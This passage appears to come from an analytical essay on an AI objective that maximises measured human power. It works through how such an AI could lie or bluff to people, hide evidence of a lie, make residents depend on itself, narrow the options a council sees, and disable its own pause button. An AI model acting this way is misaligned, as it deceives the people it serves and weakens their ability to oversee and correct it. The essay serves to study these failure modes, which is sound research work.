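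If the AI convinces her that she can keep going, her effective chance of success rises and her new belief is correct. Most people would call this encouragement. But the measure is incomplete, because its equations don't determine which solution describes her. Heitzig and Potham consider finding one by starting at β = 0 and gradually raising it, then explain why this method may fail. Two estimators using the same facts and formula could therefore produce different estimates of her power, and an AI that assumed she was in the optimistic state would have no reason to encourage her.

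An AI can choose among outcomes without lying when more than one set of beliefs would prove correct if people acted on it. Suppose any three of five neighbours could pay for a footbridge. Whichever three the AI names, everyone's beliefs turn out to be correct, but the AI has decided who pays.

### Whether a useful falsehood is acceptable

Heitzig and Potham defend their design by noting that such effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power, so it isn't clear that anyone should consider them undesirable. In the 2025 paper they add that the larger total might justify the manipulation in the two-person example. The 2026 paper repeats the general defence but specifies that the increase is in long-term power as the AI's formula measures it.

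The defence has some merit, because the five neighbours want a bridge and the lie makes them more likely to get one. If they had agreed beforehand to let the AI tell them whatever would get the bridge paid for, the deception would be part of their own plan. But the measure doesn't require the AI to ask for that agreement.

An increase in the aggregate can also leave some people worse off. In the two-person example, one person would have defected under true beliefs and been certain to reach her goal. The lie reduces her chance to three quarters, which takes her from 0 to −0.83 bits, while the other person rises from −3.17 to −0.83. A tax can also move resources between people, but the person who pays it knows about it and can object, whereas the AI takes something from her by making sure she doesn't know what is happening.

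Another objection is about whose decision the contribution was. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes the ordinary view that if someone deceives a person about what a button does and she presses it, she is the deceiver's tool. People would probably say the same of the neighbours. Even if that view rests on a confused idea of free will, as the essay argues, the AI told five people something that was false according to its own model.

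The lie also gives power to whoever chooses the AI's messages. That person can get the five neighbours to pay for a bridge, and could probably get them to pay for something they don't want. P leaves out this power because it includes only what the neighbours can achieve, and by that measure all five have gained.

The neighbours may also discover the lie. If they compare receipts, they will see that five people paid, and they may not believe the AI the next time it truthfully says that it needs three contributors. Because the formula counts later power, an AI whose behaviour model includes this loss of trust would lie less. It would also have a reason to hide the receipts, since it loses trust only if people discover the lie.

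One possible reply is to count knowing the truth among people's goals, since she might want to know how many neighbours are paying. If the footbridge and this knowledge are the only goals at stake, the honest plan gives a sum of 0.73² + 1 = 1.53, which is higher than the lie's 0.99² = 0.98. But if the bridge leads to five places that she can't otherwise reach, and each of them is a goal, the honest plan gives 5 × 0.73² + 1 = 3.66, which is lower than the lie's 5 × 0.99² = 4.90. Knowing the truth is only one goal in the sum, so enough other goals can outweigh it.

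### A penalty for wrong beliefs

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest that a penalty in the AI's objective might reduce its incentive to lie about other people. The penalty is the "Shannon divergence" between what a person believes others will do and what the AI's model predicts they will do. A divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they agree. Heitzig and Potham don't give a formula or a weight for the penalty, and they don't test the idea.

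Suppose the AI multiplies the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1 bit, by some weight and subtracts the result from P. In the two-person example, each person is certain that the other will defect, but both cooperate. The divergence is therefore 1 bit per person, or 2 bits in total. The lie raises P by 1.49 bits, so the penalty exceeds the gain for any weight above about 0.75.

However, the AI could tell a less extreme lie. A person in this example cooperates as long as she thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to defect. If the AI leaves both people just above that level, they behave as before, but the total divergence falls to about 0.8 bits. The weight would then have to be about 1.9 to cancel the same gain. A penalty of this kind discourages lies without ruling them out, and vague lies are the ones that still work with the smallest penalty.

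Another common formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be infinite when someone is certain of something that never happens. That would rule out the version of the lie that she believes completely. But if she keeps a 1 per cent doubt, the divergence drops to 6.6 bits, and a large enough gain in power could still outweigh it.

The 2026 paper widens the comparison to "human beliefs" and the AI's model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham point out that the AI would then also have a reason to share its model with people. This would help the resident waiting for a neighbour who rarely comes. It could also harm people's privacy, since the AI could reduce the penalty by telling everyone when each neighbour is likely to be out.

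The penalty also treats the AI's model as the truth, even though that model averages over all the goals other people might have instead of using their actual goals. For example, it might give a woman's sister an even chance of going to the cinema when the woman knows her sister hates films. The woman's belief is more accurate than the forecast, but it adds 0.31 bits to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A penalty that uses this forecast therefore gives the AI a reason to make her less sure of something she is right about.

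### Falsehoods the penalty misses

The penalty depends only on how far beliefs about people diverge from forecasts about people, so it doesn't detect lies about the AI itself. Suppose the AI tells the five neighbours that it will cancel the footbridge unless all five pay, although it intends to go ahead with three contributions. Each neighbour correctly expects the other four to pay but wrongly thinks that her own contribution is decisive. All five try to pay, and they get the bridge with probability 0.99, as they did under the original lie. The divergence is zero because the only false belief is about the AI.

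If the AI bound itself to this rule, the neighbours would get the bridge only when all five remembered to pay, which has probability 0.59. The AI therefore does better by bluffing than by making a binding commitment. In the 2025 design, the bluff would achieve nothing, because people ignore any statement that doesn't bind the AI. In the 2026 design, the bluff would be worthwhile if the behaviour model were trained on people who believe announcements.

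The penalty also does not cover false beliefs about physical options. Suppose a resident can reach any of four places by a shortcut across a railway line, with a 10 per cent risk of an accident that would stop her from reaching any of them. The shortcut gives her log₂(4 × 0.9²) = 1.70 bits, and a longer, safe route gives her 2 bits. If she ignores warnings about trains, the AI can raise her effective power by falsely telling her that workers have closed the crossing. Her beliefs about other people's behaviour may be perfectly accurate, so the AI can tell this lie without penalty.

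An AI can overestimate a person's power without anyone lying if its world model wrongly treats a promise as binding. In the button example, the model may record that a label removes every other response from the list, when a later software update or an instruction from the operator could override it. The AI would then estimate the power of the person pressing the buttons at 0.70 bits. If there is an even chance that an override leaves her with neither task, the true sum is 2 × (0.9 × 0.5)² = 0.405, or −1.3 bits. She would have been better off if the AI had done A, and this is true whenever the chance of an override is above about 21 per cent. She is the only person involved, so there are no beliefs about others for the penalty to compare.

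A wider check could compare a person's own estimate of her success with the AI's estimate. It would need evidence of what she actually expects, because the pessimistic estimate in the 2025 design would show a gap even for people with sensible beliefs. In the two-person example, the check would show that both people expect a one-third chance of success but have a three-quarters chance. It would miss the lie to the five neighbours, because each of them expects to get the bridge and has a 99 per cent chance of getting it, even though they are wrong about how that comes about.

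A developer could also forbid the AI to say anything that its model marks as false. That rule would block the lie about the neighbours' contributions, the bluff about cancelling the bridge and the story about the closed crossing, however much power each would add. It would not block the promise about the buttons, because the AI's model contains the mistake that the AI passes on to the person.

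## How hidden dependencies conceal concentrated power

The override that could cancel the AI's promise about the buttons is a *hidden dependency*, meaning a condition that someone else controls and that a person's options depend on without her knowing it. One hidden dependency can affect many options at once. When it does, an estimator that counts options one at a time will overstate how secure they are.

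Suppose a woman applies to ten employers, each of which accepts half of its applicants. If they decide independently, her chance of at least one offer is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. If they all use the same filter, they all accept her or all reject her, and her chance is 50 per cent. In both cases she sees ten employers and each employer accepts half of its applicants, so neither she nor any single employer has a reason to notice the difference.

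The formula for individual power can also fail to reflect the shared filter, because it adds up her chances goal by goal. If the goals are "has the job at employer 1", "has the job at employer 2" and so on up to employer 10, each has a chance of one half. With ζ = 2, the sum is 10 × (1/2)² = 2.5, or 1.32 bits, with or without the filter. The filter changes the figure only if the list also includes the goal "has a job". Her power is then 1.81 bits with independent employers and 1.46 bits with the shared filter. Heitzig and Potham's remedy of treating each single state as a goal would exclude this goal, because many different states satisfy it.

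Aggregate power P responds more strongly to a shared filter if the estimator knows who will pass. Suppose two applicants want the same ten jobs, and the filters depend on fixed traits, not luck. With separate filters, each applicant passes five. With a shared filter, one passes all ten and the other none. Each applicant's present situation counts as one more goal, already reached, so each has log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits with separate filters. With a shared filter, one has log₂ 11 = 3.5 bits and the other has 0. With ξ = 1, P falls from 1.58 to −0.13, although there are ten passes in both cases.

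### Ten residents and one owner

A belief-based measure can record a large concentration of power as an improvement. Take ten residents who can each rely on four services, so that each has 2 bits. One of them then quietly buys control of all the services and gains 10 bits. The other nine fall to 0 bits, but they still believe they have 2 because nothing they can see has changed. With ξ = 1, P changes as follows:

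| | Sum over the ten people | P |
|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 | −1.32 |
| After, from real options | 9 × 1 + 1/4096 ≈ 9.00 | −3.17 |
| After, from believed options | 9 × 1/4 + 1/4096 ≈ 2.25 | −1.17 |

True aggregate power falls by 1.85 bits, while believed aggregate power rises by 0.15 bits. Raising inequality aversion to ξ = 2 increases the true fall to 3.85 bits, but the believed figure still rises by 0.15 bits, because the nine residents' terms don't change and the owner's term shrinks to almost nothing.

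An estimate of the nine residents' effective options depends on how often the owner will refuse them services, and one could argue that they have lost nothing if he keeps the services running. If he withholds services with probability q, each resident's sum is 4(1 − q)², so she falls to 0 bits only if he refuses half the time. At q = 10 per cent she has 1.7 bits and P is −1.47, still lower than before the purchase. But if the estimator expects him to refuse less than about 5 per cent of the time, P is higher than before. The takeover can therefore also score as an improvement on a measure of effective options, even when the estimator forecasts the owner's behaviour correctly.

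A low refusal rate is not very reassuring if the owner rarely cuts people off only because they are afraid to criticise him. The formula can account for this if the list of goals includes some that would anger him. Suppose a resident could use any one of four services and either criticise the owner or keep quiet. That gives eight goals, or 3 bits. If he would cut her off for criticising him, she can reach only the four goals in which she keeps quiet, or 2 bits. The threat reduces her measured power by 1 bit even if he never carries it out. An estimator will miss this loss if it lists only the services, or if it learns the owner's refusal rate from a town where nobody criticises him.

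### Votes that could not change a result

Anyone who knows a voting body's rules can calculate how much influence each member has, and that influence can differ greatly from the member's number of votes. A well-known example is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York. Lecture notes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham give its 1964 votes as 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with 58 of the 115 needed to pass a motion. The lawyer John Banzhaf argued that three of the six districts held all the power.

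He listed every group of members whose combined votes would pass a motion, then marked as critical each member whose departure would make the group fail. On the Nassau board, any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes, enough to pass a motion without anyone else. Any one of those three, even with all three smaller members, had at most 56, which was not enough. A motion therefore passed exactly when at least two of the three largest members voted for it.

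Of the 32 winning groups, 24 contain exactly two of the three largest members, and both are critical. The other eight contain all three, so the group can spare any one of them. That makes 48 critical positions, 16 for each of the three largest members and none for the rest. North Hempstead had 21 votes, 18 per cent of the total, but could never change a result.

Its supervisor would not have learned this from how often she won. If the other members voted at random, she would have been on the winning side half the time, compared with three quarters of the time for one of the largest members. Real members often agree, so she might have been on the winning side of most votes without ever affecting the outcome.

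However, a court record casts doubt on the quota. Gibson (1970), in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, wrote for New York's highest court that the town of Hempstead had 57.12 per cent of the county's population but only 49.6 per cent of the board's vote. Hempstead's two seats had 31 votes each, and 62 votes out of 115 would be 53.9 per cent. If 62 votes were 49.6 per cent, the total was 125 and a majority was 63. The county charter barred any town from casting more than half of the total vote, which may explain why the board based its majority on a total larger than the number of votes its members could cast.

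Counting again with a quota of 63 gives a different distribution of power:

| Member | Votes | Times critical if 58 votes pass a motion | Times critical if 63 votes pass a motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, first seat | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Hempstead, second seat | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 16 | 11 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| Long Beach | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 0 | 3 |

With a quota of 63, the two Hempstead supervisors together are one vote short, and even a member with 2 votes can supply it. The three smallest members then hold 13 of the 54 critical positions. The textbook claim that they had no power therefore follows from the textbook quota and may never have been true of the real board. Either way, an estimator who had the right votes but the wrong quota would badly misjudge the members' power.

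The county later wrote this kind of calculation into law. According to Neaher (1984), in *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board*, a 1972 law measured each supervisor's power by the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote and guaranteed every town and city some power. Under the 1982 plan, one extra vote still gave Long Beach about three times Glen Cove's voting power, with 5.77 per cent for its 7 votes against 1.92 per cent for Glen Cove's 6. In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), a later federal suit against the board, the complaint attributed the weighted voting method to Banzhaf himself.

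Shareholders also cast weighted votes, and chains of ownership make their power harder to see. Suppose eight companies with different names supply a town's eight services, one holding company owns 51 per cent of each, and one man owns 51 per cent of the holding company. He can outvote everyone else at both levels, although his share of the eight companies' capital is only 0.51², or 26 per cent. Adding another 51 per cent holding company to the chain would reduce his share to 13 per cent without reducing his control. A resident would still see eight suppliers. If each supplier were independent and had a 10 per cent chance of cutting her off, her chance of losing all eight would be one in 100 million, but it would be 10 per cent if one owner with the same chance of cutting her off decided for all of them.

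### One screening company and many employers

Real hiring partly resembles the shared-filter example. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies an *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Its data come from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms, and cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

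Applicants played online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. Employers usually rejected applicants the model didn't recommend.

Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results if she applied to a second employer within 330 days, though she might have expected a fresh assessment. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company, but few applicants encountered the same model at two employers. More often, different models assessed the same game results.

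Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications. If rejections had been independent at that rate, the two figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate and also found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

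They then ran a simulation that separates actual from effective options, in which pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants on 495 models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. Every one of the 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 models. A perfectly informed adviser could therefore have sent each of them to a position where they would pass the filter, but without one they had to guess. If applicants chose from positions that shared applicants with those they had applied to, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed ten.

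Sharing a vendor may not have caused the excess of total rejections. Some applicants may suit fewer jobs than others, and ten separate human recruiters would also tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of applicants' quality, which they acknowledge limits their finding. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejections there matched what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences that would lead independent recruiters to agree. The comparison may therefore overstate the shared vendor's effect.

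Pooling the same records across positions can hide who loses. For all positions combined, Black applicants' selection rate was above four fifths of the highest group's rate, the usual threshold for scrutiny under American employment law. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions fell below the threshold by a statistically significant margin, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants had applied to at least one of them.

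Breaking up a monoculture would not help everyone it excludes. If ten vacancies attract twenty applicants, ten people go without a job however many hiring filters there are. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses an argument that excluded people can reasonably reject a monoculture only if a feasible alternative would reduce exclusion and not just move it to others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports Peng and Garg's (2024) finding that a monoculture can help applicants find viable matches, though it makes outcomes more variable for people at high risk of rejection.

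If employers used different filters, they would at least spread rejections over more people, and the filters need not be worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites earlier work showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models disagree about the same individual. When all employers use the same one of these models, a person whom it rejects but another would have passed loses every job because of an arbitrary choice of model.

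Employers that use different vendors may still screen applicants in similar ways. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems will fail the same people more often if they share components such as training data or an underlying model. If so, an estimate based on the number of vendors would overstate how many separate chances an applicant has.

### Second opinions from similar models

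Shared components also make it less useful to ask several AI systems whether a hidden dependency exists. Suppose a resident asks three systems whether the company can cut off her services, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.8 per cent of cases. If they always err together, that figure rises to 20 per cent, and she learns no more from asking three systems than from asking one.

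Copies of the same model come close to the second case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents running on the same model. N agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten of these agents are equivalent to about 1.4. A simulated market of ten honest agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the other nine agents clearly added little.

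Models from different companies may not be very independent of each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes.

Those correlations overstate how alike the models are. The paper defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never shared any information. Unpredictable events surprise everyone, so a fair test would compare the models with independent human forecasters on the same questions.

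### Failures that reveal a shared supplier

People often discover a shared supplier when it fails. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, interrupted Snapchat, Signal and many other services on the same day. In November a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, interrupted X and ChatGPT. Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar risk in hiring. As of May 2023, more than 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, and a long failure there could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

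Outages are useful evidence because they can reveal dependencies that nobody has admitted to. But a service that stays up may either have a working backup or depend on the supplier in a way the fault didn't affect. An accident also cuts off everyone at once, while someone who controls a service can cut off one person without her neighbours noticing. Outage records therefore help to find shared infrastructure but provide little evidence of who could use it against whom.

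Whether an estimator should care that failures coincide depends on a parameter that has not come up so far. Heitzig and Potham's long-term figure has an exponent ρ (unrelated to the correlation above) that sets the aversion to uncertainty. For a single later moment, with their aversion to uneven power over time set to 1, the figure is

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−P))^ρ]

where E is the average over everything that might happen. Suppose ten residents each have 3 bits, with a 10 per cent chance of dropping to 0 because their supplier fails. With ξ and ρ both at 1, L is −1.09 whether they have ten separate suppliers or one. The formula then only adds up each resident's expected loss, so it doesn't matter whether the losses come together. With ρ at 2, L is −2.38 for separate suppliers and −3.51 for a shared one.

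Heitzig and Potham point out that ρ = 1 has a practical advantage, because an AI can then calculate the figure one step at a time. But with this setting, the estimate doesn't distinguish between ten small failures and one that hits the whole town. The difference matters a great deal, because residents whose bus still runs can give a lift to those whose bus doesn't.

### Losing control without a noticeable moment

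Some dependencies grow so gradually that no outage or purchase marks their start. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation, discusses a mathematical model he built with his colleague Alvin Moon. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to track how many humans and how many AI systems belong to the coalitions that can decide a matter, and how those numbers change.

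Boudreaux describes three ways people can lose control. Organisations can automate humans out of a decision, AI systems can in effect become members of the deciding group, or an AI can choose which options the humans see. He calls the last *agenda control* and considers it the most subtle, because people don't know about the options the AI has left out.

Banzhaf's count would not detect agenda control. Suppose a town council could adopt any of 16 plans, and an AI narrows them to two before each meeting. Each councillor is critical just as often as before, and the debate may be just as lively. But the council now chooses between two plans, so it has 1 bit of choice instead of 4. Whoever decides how the AI makes its shortlist has the other 3 bits. If the AI had cut the list by one plan a year, each meeting would have felt the same as the one before.

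Each decision to hand a task to an AI can be sensible by itself. A council that leaves bus timetables to an AI may gain time for more important matters, so its power may rise. The problem is the combined effect of thousands of such steps. Boudreaux suggests watching trends such as how often people override the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate needs careful interpretation because it also falls when the AI's advice improves.

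He gives three reasons why the process might be hard to reverse. AI systems in control would have to agree to give it up, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing the systems from many organisations at once would be costly. The model is a mathematical argument, so it can show that people could lose control in this way, but not how likely or how fast that would be.

### When the AI itself is the dependency

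An AI that estimates people's effective options can correctly account for their dependence on the company, the owner and the cloud provider but overlook their dependence on the AI itself. If it assumes in its world model that it will always be there, it will count every service it runs as dependable and have no reason to preserve any alternative.

Heitzig and Potham propose a hedge in an appendix to the 2026 paper. A developer adds to the world model some chance that the AI will stop working, after which it does nothing. Suppose a resident has 3 bits while the AI runs and 0 when it doesn't, and the chance of failure is 10 per cent. With all the aversion parameters at 1, her long-term figure for a single later moment is

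L = −log₂(0.9 × 2⁻³ + 0.1 × 2⁰) = −log₂ 0.2125 = 2.2 bits

A plain average, without the extra weight on bad outcomes, would give 2.7 bits.

The hedge can change what the AI does. Suppose the AI could instead spend part of its budget keeping the old bus line and clinic open. The resident would then have 2.5 bits while the AI runs and 2 bits if it stops.

| Assumed chance that the AI fails | AI replaces the old services | AI keeps the old services going |
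|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 bits | 2.5 bits |
| 1% | 2.9 bits | 2.5 bits |
| 10% | 2.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 50% | 0.8 bits | 2.2 bits |

The AI prefers to keep the old services when the assumed chance is above about 6.5 per cent. Below that, it makes her dependent on itself and counts this as a gain.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest including a chance that the AI becomes corrupted and starts to minimise human power, which would be worse than if it stopped. Including this chance would reveal dependencies that the first hedge misses. For example, if the AI holds the keys to the old clinic, the clinic may survive the AI's failure, but a corrupted AI could lock it. An AI that accounted for this possibility would have a reason not to hold the keys.

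Greater dependence on an AI also gives it a stronger reason to take away people's option of pausing it. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can enable or disable its own pause button. The button gives a person one extra bit of power, but she loses the AI's help whenever she presses it. For a resident who has 3 bits with that help and 0 without it, their formulas imply that an AI that weighs the future heavily will leave the button enabled only if it expects her to press it less than about 14 per cent of the time. (The paper's approximation gives about a third, but it doesn't follow from the paper's own definition of power.) If she would still have 2 bits without the AI, it would always leave the button enabled.

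### Who sets the chance of failure

The hedge depends entirely on the estimated chance of failure, which both the AI and its developer are likely to set too low. An AI that learns this chance from experience will have seen few failures or none, because it learns only while it runs. A developer has a reason to enter a low figure, because a high one makes the product spend money on old bus lines. Outage records give a fair estimate for technical faults, but no such records exist for an AI becoming corrupted or a company raising its prices tenfold.

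Heitzig and Potham recommend that the AI's assumed chance of failure at each step exceed the rate at which it discounts the future. An AI that discounts by 1 per cent per step must then assume a chance of failure above 1 per cent per step, so it expects to fail within 100 steps on average. With daily steps, that is a little over three months. Few developers would believe this figure, and Heitzig and Potham don't treat it as a forecast, but it works as a safety margin.

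A safety margin can also be too large. Suppose the resident would have 1 bit if the AI did nothing for her, and the only available help gives her 3 bits while it lasts and leaves her with 0 afterwards. The AI would refuse to help if the chance of failure were above 43 per cent. Because the margin trades residents' present convenience against their later security, they have a better claim to set it than the developer or the AI. They could set different margins for different services, because losing the clinic for a week is worse than losing the evening classes.

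The hedge also requires a second estimate, of how much power each resident would have without the AI, and this is just as hard to obtain. As old skills fade and suppliers close, that power may fall for years while the world model keeps the original estimate. Occasional drills in which the AI stops serving for a while could supply better data.

### Dependence that does little harm

Almost everyone depends on farmers, power stations and strangers who keep to their side of the road, and few people feel oppressed by it. Boudreaux himself says that in many ways his agency has grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations that he never thought he could. The figures partly support this reply. A resident with 3 bits and a 10 per cent risk of losing everything has a long-term figure of 2.2 bits, which is more than the 2 bits she might have had securely without the AI. A measure that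 penalised all dependence would favour the secure 2 bits, even though they give her less power in the long term.

Depending on farmers is mostly harmless because there are many of them, none can starve a particular customer, and they lose money when they refuse to sell. The company in the town has no competitor, can cut off a single resident, and might gain by doing so. These features matter more than how many things a person relies on. An estimator can look for them by asking who could withhold each service, from whom, and what the resident would do next.

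It also matters whether the resident knows that the AI may fail. If she does, she can keep a bicycle and the number of a doctor in the next town. If these would leave her with 1 bit after a failure instead of 0, her long-term figure at a 10 per cent risk rises from 2.2 to 2.6 bits. Telling her about the dependency therefore adds about 0.4 bits, even though it does not reduce the risk and may make her feel less powerful.

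## Testing whether reported options exist

A resident can prepare for a shutoff only if somebody finds out that one company could cause it. To learn which options are real, an estimator could ask onlookers, ask the resident, have people try the services, or calculate from a world model. For the earlier four-button machine, asking the woman who uses it measures her perceived power, having her try to produce each outcome measures her effective power, and having someone who knows the wiring try measures her actual power. An onlooker who has read the labels would report 2 bits in all five situations compared earlier.

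The onlooker therefore notices nothing wrong, and the person who knows the wiring detects only the machine whose buttons all do the same thing. Asking the woman about her options and then having her try them gives a different pair of scores in each of the five situations, so the two methods together can distinguish them all. They would still confuse a woman who knows of only one button out of four with a woman who has no choice and knows it, because both women score 0 by both methods. Someone who knows the wiring could tell those two cases apart.

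### Asking who is powerful

Political scientists argued for decades about whether reputation is a good guide to power. For *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter studied Atlanta by asking who its leaders were. He collected about 175 names, and a panel of judges who knew the city cut the list to 40. Hunter concluded that a small group, mostly businessmen, decided the city's policies among themselves and that officials largely carried them out.

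Robert Dahl objected that a reputation for power may be wrong. He proposed looking for decisions on which the supposed rulers disagreed with other people, and checking who won. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he traced decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. Different people prevailed in each field, and few had much influence in more than one.

Dahl's method would detect the machine with identical buttons, as long as the researcher knew what the woman wanted when she pressed. It would detect the swapped labels once she wanted either of the two outcomes whose labels were swapped. It would probably miss the case where the woman knows of only one button, because the record would show her pressing it every time, as if she preferred it.

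In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised the more serious objection that powerful people can keep an issue from ever reaching a decision. Their example is a professor who resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he expects no support or fears looking disloyal. The minutes record no conflict. In the town, if nobody dares to criticise the owner of the services, no disputes will occur, and a study of decisions will find none that he won.

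Matthew Crenson looked for such missing issues by comparing places. *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) describes two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against dirty air in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation was enough to delay the issue, even though the company did little that anyone could observe. If so, Hunter's question about reputation was worth asking, since a reputation for power can stop people from acting. But any two cities differ in many ways, and this kind of comparison can't rule out other causes of the delay.

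In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that power can shape what people want and what they think possible, so that they have no grievance to suppress. A resident who has never imagined a choice of bus companies won't complain that there is only one. Critics asked how an outsider could know that she would want something else. Lukes proposed looking at what people do when the pressure on them weakens, which occasionally lets researchers check the claim.

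The formula for individual power I partly avoids this dispute. It counts every possible goal, so the estimator doesn't have to claim that a resident secretly wants another bus company. But the estimator still has to predict what she would do if she wanted one, and her past behaviour provides little evidence for that prediction.

Onlookers may also have their own idea of what power is. In *Reverse-Engineering an Intuitive Psychology of Power*, Okoroafor, Saxe and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on how people judge which of two players has more power in 30 economic games. They compared these judgements with three formal models, based on differences between the players in expected resources, control over the other's resources, and number of options. Expected resources and number of options together matched the judgements best.

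The best-fitting pair leaves out control over the other player's resources, which of the three is the most similar to the company's power over the residents. Onlookers who judged the town this way would see eight services and rising comfort, and might give little weight to the shutoff. However, the experiments used simple two-player games and tested how people judge power, not whether those judgments are correct. Expected resources also don't affect I, so a prosperous person with no choices could look powerful to onlookers but score 0 bits.

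### Asking people about themselves

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, lists people's own reports among the possible signs that they have lost power. It also explains why figures on AI use are a poor substitute for these reports. If everyone has an AI write their code, they may have lost control of their work or may be getting more of what they want, and telling which requires further evidence, such as interviews.

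Development economists have spent years improving such reports, because many aid programmes aim to give women more say in their households. For *Using Machine Learning and Qualitative Interviews to Design a Five-Question Survey Module for Women's Agency* (2023), Seema Jayachandran and colleagues interviewed 209 married women in the Indian state of Haryana at length and scored each interview for agency. The women also answered a large set of closed questions. An algorithm picked the five questions that best predicted the interview scores, and these five did as well as the full set.

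This result is useful to anyone who wants to survey a whole town, although the benchmark was itself a conversation. A high correlation shows that short answers agree with long ones, but a woman who is mistaken about what she could do may be mistaken in both.

Researchers can observe what people will give up money to get, rather than relying on what they say. In *Measuring and Changing Control* (2018), Ingvild Almås and colleagues studied poor households in Macedonia, where a programme paid families to keep their children in secondary school. It paid the mother in some randomly chosen municipalities and the head of the household in others. The researchers then offered women a choice between money for themselves and a larger sum for their husbands. Many women gave up household income to receive the money themselves. Women gave up less in municipalities where the programme paid mothers, which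 Almås and colleagues interpret as a sign that the payments had given them more control.

A low price is hard to interpret by itself. A woman who shares all decisions with her husband has no reason to pay, because the money is as useful in his hands as in hers. If he takes whatever she receives, she has no reason to pay either.

Choices with money at stake also reveal only what people believe. The stakes give people a reason to be sincere, but they don't correct mistakes. Suppose that getting the outcome she wants from the four-button machine is worth €10 to the woman, and that a stranger will press a button at random unless she buys the right to press one herself. If she believes the labels, she expects the right to raise her chance from one quarter to 1, so she will pay up to €7.50 for it. She will pay the same even if all the buttons do the same thing and the right is worthless. If the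 buttons always work as labeled but she thinks each works only half the time, she will offer at most €3.75 for a right that is really worth €7.50.

An easier improvement is to ask people for predictions and check them. The forum post suggests that people have less power when they are less able to predict what a system will do. If the woman predicts what each button will do before pressing it, she gets all four right when the labels are correct, two when one pair of labels is swapped, and one when all the buttons do the same thing. In the town, the estimator could ask residents how long they expect to wait for a repair they have already ordered. This takes almost no extra work because the repair will happen anyway.

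### Having people try

In a trial, the estimator gives someone a goal, such as seeing a doctor tonight, and records whether she reaches it. This is the most direct measure of effective options, provided the estimator chooses people, goals and times at random. If one attempt in 100 fails, 299 random trials have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

Random trials are much worse at finding a refusal that targets a few people. If the company has cut off one resident in 200 for criticising it, a trial with 100 randomly chosen residents has a 61 per cent chance of including nobody who was cut off. The estimator would need about 600 residents to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. It would do better to concentrate on the people the company has most reason to refuse, such as those who have recently complained.

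The estimator should fix the goal before the trial starts. The forum post gives the example of an artist, who is empowered if she can realise a particular vision, whereas producing art by prompting current AI systems is more like curation. A tester who may accept any attractive picture will report success whether she makes it herself or prompts an AI system for it. If she has to produce a picture she described beforehand, the trial will measure how much control she had.

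A tester paid to reach the clinic tonight will look up the number and keep calling, where an ordinary resident might have given up. Her result then lies somewhere between effective and actual power. A tester also learns just from hearing the goal that it may be possible, so the woman who knew of one button might start looking for others.

Some options are too harmful or drastic to try just as a test. A test call for an ambulance can take it away from a patient, and people won't sell their houses just to find out whether they can. The estimator can test the first steps of such options, but the obstacle may come at the last one. Similarly, submitting an appeal shows little about whether an appeals procedure works until somebody has decided the appeal.

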